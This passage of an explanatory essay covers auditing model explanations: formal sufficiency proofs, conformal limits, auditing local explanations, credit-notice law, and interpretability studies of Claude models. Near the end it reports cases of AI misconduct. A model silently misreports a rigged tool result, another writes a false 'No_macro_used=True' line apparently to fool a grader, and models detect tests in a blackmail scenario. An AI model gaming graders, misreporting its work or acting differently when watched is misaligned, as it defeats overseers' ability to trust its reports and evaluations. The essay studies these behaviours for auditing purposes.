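The input on the left keeps the original values for the features in S and takes all the others from x̃. The explanation is minimal if dropping any single feature from S would make it insufficient. If a rejected loan applicant receives a sufficient explanation, then as long as the entries it names stay the same, no allowed change to the other entries could reverse the decision.

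To find a minimal explanation, the program starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. Each time it calls a verifier, which computes what outputs are possible when the dropped features vary. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three input features. With two of them fixed, the score for the predicted class stays between 46 and 55, and the score for the other class between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the prediction cannot change.

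Suppose the film-review model calls a review positive when the score is at least 0.5, and any word outside the explanation may disappear. "Wonderful" alone is then a minimal sufficient explanation, because it guarantees a score of 0.6. So is "superb". The program returns whichever word it tries to drop last. The proof is correct either way, but it doesn't show that the word was necessary.

Finding the proof is slow because the program calls the verifier once per feature, and each call solves an NP-complete problem, which no known method can do quickly in every case. To save time, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges always contain those of the original, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program splits some neurons again and retries. The table gives average times per image and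 the share of explanations from Anchors that were sufficient.

| Images | Anchors: time | Anchors: sufficient | Proof on full network | Proof with merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.56 s | 25% | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.17 s | 3% | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.14 s | 17% | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

These low shares don't contradict the guarantee that comes with Anchors, because a rule that holds 95% of the time can have many counterexamples, and a single one makes an explanation insufficient. Explanations with proofs can also be hard to read. With a limit of 100 seconds, those for handwritten digits contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels.

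### How large a model the proofs can reach

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) says that earlier methods for minimal explanations could handle networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero. The paper also tests a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing a minute for each verifier call. After several hours per image, the verifier had found no counterexamples. The method then has to keep every pixel it couldn't decide about, so the explanation covers much of the image.

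De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report the undecided features separately. In a small classifier for breast tumours with nine features, the standard method lists three, but includes two of them only because the verifier ran out of time. The new method lets undecided features vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It lists four features and marks three as decisive, because the verifier found a change that alters the prediction, and one as undecided. The new method can also produce such explanations for the large network. The guarantee is weaker, but the reader can see which features the verifier found a counterexample for.

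Proofs take less computation for simpler models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. For these models, the number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows features to interact, but reports that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. A bank could get such proofs by choosing an additive model for its loan decisions, but an auditor of a large language model cannot expect them.

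A stability certificate guarantees less. It guarantees that if the input starts with only the named features, adding others back, often up to a fixed number, won't change the prediction. In the film-review model, "wonderful" alone gives a positive prediction, and adding words can only raise the score, so the prediction is stable. "Recommend" alone scores 0.4, and adding either of the other words changes the prediction to positive.

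Bassan and colleagues mention two ways to make such guarantees easier to compute. Xue and colleagues (2023) smooth the model, and Jin and colleagues (2025) redefine what counts as sufficient. Smoothing means averaging the model's outputs over many random alterations of the input, so the certificate applies to the averaged model. An auditor has to check that this averaged model is the one that made the decision.

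### Why an error rate cannot hold for every case

Proofs are based on the model itself, but most error estimates come from other cases with known answers. Conformal prediction is a standard way to get such an estimate without assuming a particular data distribution. Suppose a bank uses a quick explainer and also computes exact attributions for 99 past applicants. It finds the gap between each applicant's quick and exact attributions for credit use, then takes the 95th smallest gap. For a new applicant from the same population, the quick attribution plus or minus this gap contains the exact one with a probability of at least 95%.

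That probability is an average over applicants. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts an interval for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the doctor's intervals can be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right for everyone else.

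A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee given their own age, history and symptoms. Earlier researchers proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible if the features vary continuously and the guarantee must hold for every possible population, because the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. No past patient matches the new one exactly, so without assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, the new patient could always be an exception. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists related impossibility results for estimating means and medians.

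Barber and colleagues asked whether a compromise is possible, in which the 95% holds within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An easy way for the doctor to achieve this is to use intervals that are right for at least 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fall in one group of 10%, the error rate there is at most 0.5 / 10, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

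If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up 1% of cases, the intervals have to be right 99.95% of the time overall, which makes them 78% wider than 95% intervals. Conformal prediction also needs at least 1,999 cases with known answers to give a finite interval at the 99.95% level, compared with 19 at the 95% level.

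Choosing the groups in advance helps. A bank could calibrate separately for applicants with short and long credit histories, and each applicant would have a 95% guarantee for their own group. This is much more useful than a guarantee for applicants in general, but it still holds only on average within the group. Each group also needs its own cases with known answers.

The groups also have to be simple. A natural choice is to require the guarantee for every neighbourhood, meaning the cases within some distance of a central point. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Barber and colleagues' theorem implies that, under a slightly stricter form of the guarantee, 2,047 or fewer labelled cases are too few to improve on the easy method. Useful guarantees for neighbourhoods become possible with many more cases and fewer dimensions.

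These limits apply to an activation oracle's confidence if the auditor can calibrate it only on other answers. Calibrating by group would help if the auditor could tell which group the case belongs to, but the oracles' accuracy depended heavily on which word the model was hiding, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. The limits don't apply to a proof of sufficiency, because it concerns a function that the verifier can examine directly, or to Anchors, because the method can draw as many alterations of the same input as it needs.

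## What an auditor can establish about one explanation

How much an auditor can establish depends on what they can see and change. A consumer group usually sees only decisions and the explanations that came with them. A regulator may be able to run the model on inputs the regulator chooses, and a developer's auditors can also read and alter the model's activations.

### Checking explanations from outside

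Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask what an auditor can verify when a company has a reason to falsify the explanations it supplies. In their example, a company screens job applicants with a model and wants to appear fair. The auditor gets a random sample of applicants with the company's decisions and explanations, but can't choose the applicants or inspect the model.

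They treat an explanation of an input x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For example, the region could be all applicants with a degree and five years' experience, and the rule could be that they get an interview. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule is wrong:

L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R].

To estimate it, the auditor finds other applicants in the region and compares their decisions with the rule. By the same inequality as for local consistency, about 600 applicants give an estimate within 0.05 with 90% confidence. Finding that many takes about 60,000 decisions if the region covers 1% of all applicants, and about 600 million if it covers one in a million.

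A region's local mass is the share of the population inside it. A method's locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any of its explanations. A company can make any explanation look perfect by shrinking the region to the applicant alone, where the rule can't be wrong.

The main results concern an auditor who wants to know what share of all the explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use this share instead of the average loss, which could hide a few terrible explanations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of cases is

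n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₂ is the acceptable error in the share and ε₁ the acceptable relative error in the threshold γ. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the two terms come to 400 and 1,000,000.

The lower bound has the form

n = c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε)),

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c and k are constants. Whatever method an auditor uses with fewer cases than this, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so better statistics can't remove the problem.

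When inputs have many features, the region that an explanation covers can contain very little data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two spheres the other label. They explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies within a ball around it. A large ball includes so much of the curved surfaces that no flat boundary can separate the labels, while a small ball contains hardly any data. They prove that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d). With 20 features, that limit on the mass is less than one case in a billion, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, one for each pixel.

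The spheres are an artificial example. For real photographs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that a saliency map fits its own image and almost no other. They base this on how the maps look and don't measure locality. They think Anchors explanations of tables with few columns can be audited. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because it isn't clear what region or rule a SHAP explanation implies. As with local sufficiency, passing an audit doesn't show that the model used the features in the rule.

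Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even permission to submit invented applications would help a lot, because the auditor could then create 600 applicants inside the region instead of waiting for them to apply. The invented applicants would have to be realistic, for the same reasons that altered inputs must be.

### When the auditor can trust the explanations

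*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) starts from the opposite assumption, that the company answers truthfully and the auditor chooses the inputs. The auditor uses the explanations to learn whether a particular feature, such as sex, ever changes the model's decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision differs for 1% of such pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one where it differs.

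If a model is linear and its explanations are counterfactual, an auditor needs only one query to tell whether the model uses a feature such as sex. A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that gets a different decision. A linear model's score is w·x + b, and the shortest path from x to the decision boundary runs parallel to the weights w. If the counterfactual changes income and debt but leaves sex unchanged, the weight for sex is zero and the model does not use it.

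Other explanations help less. In the worst case, a truthful Anchors rule may provide no information beyond the decision itself, although typical rules more than halved the number of queries on census data. Seeing the path through a 1,030-node decision tree trained on credit-default records reduced the average number of queries from 905 to 54.

These savings disappear if the company lies. If it answers every query with a model other than its real one, the auditor can't tell from the answers, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check an Anchors rule by sampling inputs that fit it. But by their formula, estimating the rule's precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, while testing the feature directly takes about 300 pairs, so an auditor who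 distrusts the explanations should ignore them and test the model.

A false counterfactual is easier to expose. An auditor can check with one query whether it gets a different decision. Finding a closer input that also gets a different decision refutes the claim that the counterfactual is the closest, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim.

### What a credit notice has to get right

US credit law entitles each rejected applicant to the principal reasons for that rejection, so a high average accuracy across a lender's notices would not excuse a false one. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the lender must disclose every principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can just list "length of residence", for example. The CFPB considers more than four reasons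 unlikely to be helpful.

No particular method of choosing the reasons is required. One acceptable method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Another compares it with the average among all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a notice can name. It then switches the factors from an approved reference applicant's values to the rejected applicant's values in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score across those orders. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. This method split the joint effect evenly in the loan example.

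The choice of reference applicant can change the notice even when there are no joint effects. Suppose a model adds 0.05 points of risk for each percentage point of available credit used and 1 point for each late payment. An applicant uses 60% and has two late payments. Compared with someone who was barely approved, using 50% with no late payments, credit use contributes 0.5 points and late payments contribute 2. Compared with a very strong applicant who uses 10% and has no late payments, credit use contributes 2.5 points and late payments still contribute 2. If the notice gives only one reason, that reason would be late payments in the first case and credit use in the second.

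Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours the first comparison. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused this applicant instead of approving them, one of the official example methods compares applicants with people near the pass mark, and applicants need to learn where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the pass mark, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, with each feature set at its favourable 75th percentile.

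The setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Splitting them evenly avoids counting the same points twice, but it can hide the entry most worth correcting, as it did in the loan example. Another option is to rank entries by the effect of correcting each one alone. But if either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove it, so this ranking would credit neither. Similarly, removing only "wonderful" or only "superb" didn't change the film review's score.

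An auditor who can run the model can calculate exactly how much each factor contributed to the decision behind one notice. With ten factors, this takes 1,024 runs, one for every combination of the applicant's and the reference applicant's values. The same runs show what correcting any single entry would do. They can't show which of these quantities makes a reason "principal", because that depends on the purpose of the notice. A regulator or court has to decide that, or the lender has to state and defend its choice.

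### The current law in the US and the EU

The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars that dealt directly with this problem. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB said in the first, from 2022, that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. In the second, from 2023, it added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons are inaccurate. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first circular to 12 May 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew the second that year too.

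Shanklin and colleagues note that Regulation B's notification requirements stayed in place after the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, and that the official interpretation they rely on did not change. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, describes the amendments, which remove liability for policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programmes.

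Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the related article of the EU's data-protection law covers only fully automated ones.

It isn't clear whether a rejected borrower can use this right before 2 December 2027. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for classifying many systems as high-risk until that December date. Mondaq lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

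The new Consumer Credit Directive also lets borrowers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* dates the directive to 20 November 2026. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* adds that borrowers can give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

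A false explanation can be "clear and comprehensible", because the phrase describes how well a person can understand it. The US text is more explicit, since it requires accurate reasons. Neither text specifies how to test whether an explanation of a complex model is accurate.

### Two Claude cases that other evidence confirmed

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also check claims about what happened between the input and the output. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, to investigate several strange behaviours. These tools often get details wrong, so it matters what other evidence supported each reading.

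Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that the word "vodka" alone triggered the switch. They also examined five transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not producing foreign languages at random.

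These results led to the guess that some training examples paired a prompt someone had translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Such examples would teach the model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

That is strong evidence because the guess was unusual and came before the discovery, and because anyone with access can inspect the data without relying on the tool. The faulty examples may still have had little effect. Retraining the model without them and counting the language switches would test this directly.

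In the other case, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the testers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's result. The text mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the misreported answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

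They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the model's earlier computation of 91 had the stronger influence. The graph and the autoencoder use different methods, so their agreement is good evidence about where the reported number came from.

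The graph provides much less support for the claim about deception. It shows which number the model favoured, but a model could favour its own number with or without intending to mislead. The claim that there was no plan depends on the absence of one from the autoencoder's earlier output, and the autoencoder can miss things. An auditor should report the first claim with more confidence than the one about deception, although both came from the same few paragraphs of text.

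In a case from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, an auditor also has to separate what the code shows from what the tool's text claims about it. The model was told not to use macros, a type of shortcut in code, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Anyone can see that the line is false. The tool's text also described it as a trick to mislead the grader. An auditor could test that claim by removing every sign of grading from the task and checking whether the model still adds the false line.

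### A measure that works for groups of transcripts

No document or calculation can confirm whether a model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether signs of suspicion became more or less common when they should. For each transcript, they picked 50 random positions in the model's responses, generated a description at each, and had a language model look for references to being tested. They flagged the transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. The language model agreed with the researchers' labels on 97% of 186 descriptions.

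The tool flagged transcripts from evaluations more often than those from ordinary use. On six evaluations, pushing the model's activations towards a representation of being tested increased the share of transcripts flagged, and pushing them away reduced it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged, although several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

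The results mostly held even when the model almost never wrote that it suspected a test. The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a suspicion. The comparison based on changing activations is probably the least independent of the three because, unlike with the realism edits, the tool may simply detect the direction that the researchers added.

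This is good evidence that the measure can compare groups of transcripts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it isn't calibrated. If the tool flags 20% of transcripts, this doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 positions.

The tool can do badly on single transcripts. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected any suspicion. One reason is that 50 positions cover little of a response thousands of tokens long. But the tool's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at positions right next to where the model wrote it. These written statements give an auditor independent evidence of suspicion, which is rarely available. A transcript without a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

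The more descriptions an auditor reads, the more likely at least one is a false alarm. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false mention is about 5% in 50 descriptions and 39% in 500. The 39% figure applies to an auditor who reads a whole transcript of 500 descriptions and quotes the most striking sentence.

### Checking one sentence from the blackmail test

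The following sequence of checks draws on the evidence about all four kinds of explanation, but it is not an established auditing standard. An auditor can apply it to the sentence from the blackmail test, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The auditor must first choose which claim to test, because the sentence can be read as several. The activation may contain information that the situation looks artificial. The model may have treated the situation as a test. Or the model may have refrained from blackmail because it thought it was in a test. The last claim matters most for deciding how much weight to give the good behaviour. If it is true, the model should blackmail more often when the suspicion is removed.

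An auditor can test the prediction by intervening on this transcript. The auditor returns to a point before the model decided, weakens the representation of being tested, and lets the model continue 100 times. The auditor also runs 100 continuations with no change and 100 with a random change of the same size. Suppose the model blackmails the engineer in 2 of the unchanged runs, 3 of the runs with the random change, and 20 of the runs with the targeted change. That would be strong evidence that something in the targeted representation had made blackmail less likely. If all three numbers were about the same, the model's suspicion that it was being tested may have made no difference, or the targeted change may not have weakened that suspicion.

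Even a clear result leaves similar explanations open. "Designed to manipulate me" would also fit a model that suspects a person in the story of setting a trap, without thinking that the story is a test. To check this, the auditor can write a realistic scenario in which a colleague tries to trick the model and nothing suggests an evaluation. If the tool produces nearly the same sentence there, the sentence doesn't distinguish the two suspicions. The targeted change might also make the model less cautious in general. If so, the change should increase misconduct even in situations the model has no reason to regard as tests.

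The auditor also needs a control where the claim should be false. Internal coding sessions are too easy because they look nothing like a drama about an affair and a shutdown. A better control would be real office correspondence about personal conflicts, with the same number of descriptions generated per transcript. If the tool often describes this correspondence as a constructed scenario, it may be responding to dramatic content.

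An auditor should confirm an explanation with a tool that could fail in a different way. An activation oracle is a poor choice if it started as a copy of the same model and was trained on similar text, since it may make the same mistake as the tool that produced the explanation. A linear probe trained on other examples, with its threshold fixed beforehand, would be better. Asking the model whether the transcript came from a test is easy, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model may detect clues in the full transcript that it missed at the time, and that it may not answer honestly.

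Finally, the auditor needs an error rate from matched cases. Nobody can observe what a model suspects, so these cases have to be constructed to make suspicion very likely or very unlikely. Suppose the tool produces such a sentence in 40% of the cases where suspicion is very likely and 4% of those where it is very unlikely. If suspicion and no suspicion were equally likely beforehand, the sentence raises the probability of suspicion from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04), or about 91%.

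The 4% matches the coding sessions, where the tool flagged two of 50 transcripts. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. At 14%, the probability that the model suspected a test falls to 74%. If the tool flagged 16 of 400 matched transcripts, the rate would still be 4%, but the interval would narrow to about 2.5% to 6.4%, and the probability would be at least 86%, assuming the 40% is correct. The intervention is still needed to show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

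### How much checking each use needs

How sure an auditor has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. If W is the cost of acting on a wrong finding and M the cost of ignoring a correct one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the finding is correct exceeds

W / (W + M).

If following up a wrong lead is one-nineteenth as bad as missing a real problem, a probability of 5% is enough to justify following up. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad as a missed one, the auditor needs a probability of at least 90% to impose it. The blackmail sentence would barely meet that second threshold at 91% and would clearly miss it at 74%.

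| Use of the finding | Checks it needs |
|---|---|
| A lead for further investigation | A precise claim, compared with the prompt and output for obvious errors |
| A statement in an audit report | Also an intervention on this case, tests of close rivals and a control where the claim should be false |
| Grounds for a sanction, such as a fine or a blocked release | Also confirmation by an independently built tool and an error rate on matched cases |

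The boundaries between these uses are a matter of judgement, and a report can include a less certain finding if it states which checks are missing. A sanction also requires that the developer be able to repeat and dispute the checks. A claim about a model's internal state that leads to no testable prediction should remain a lead, however often the tool produces it.

Some findings need fewer checks because the decisive evidence doesn't depend on the interpretability tool. Once the researchers had found the faulty training examples, they could justify correcting them without knowing how often the autoencoder is wrong. A regulator that can run a lender's model can compute the disputed contributions exactly, so it doesn't need an error rate from other applicants' notices. It would still have to show that the law requires the comparison it used.
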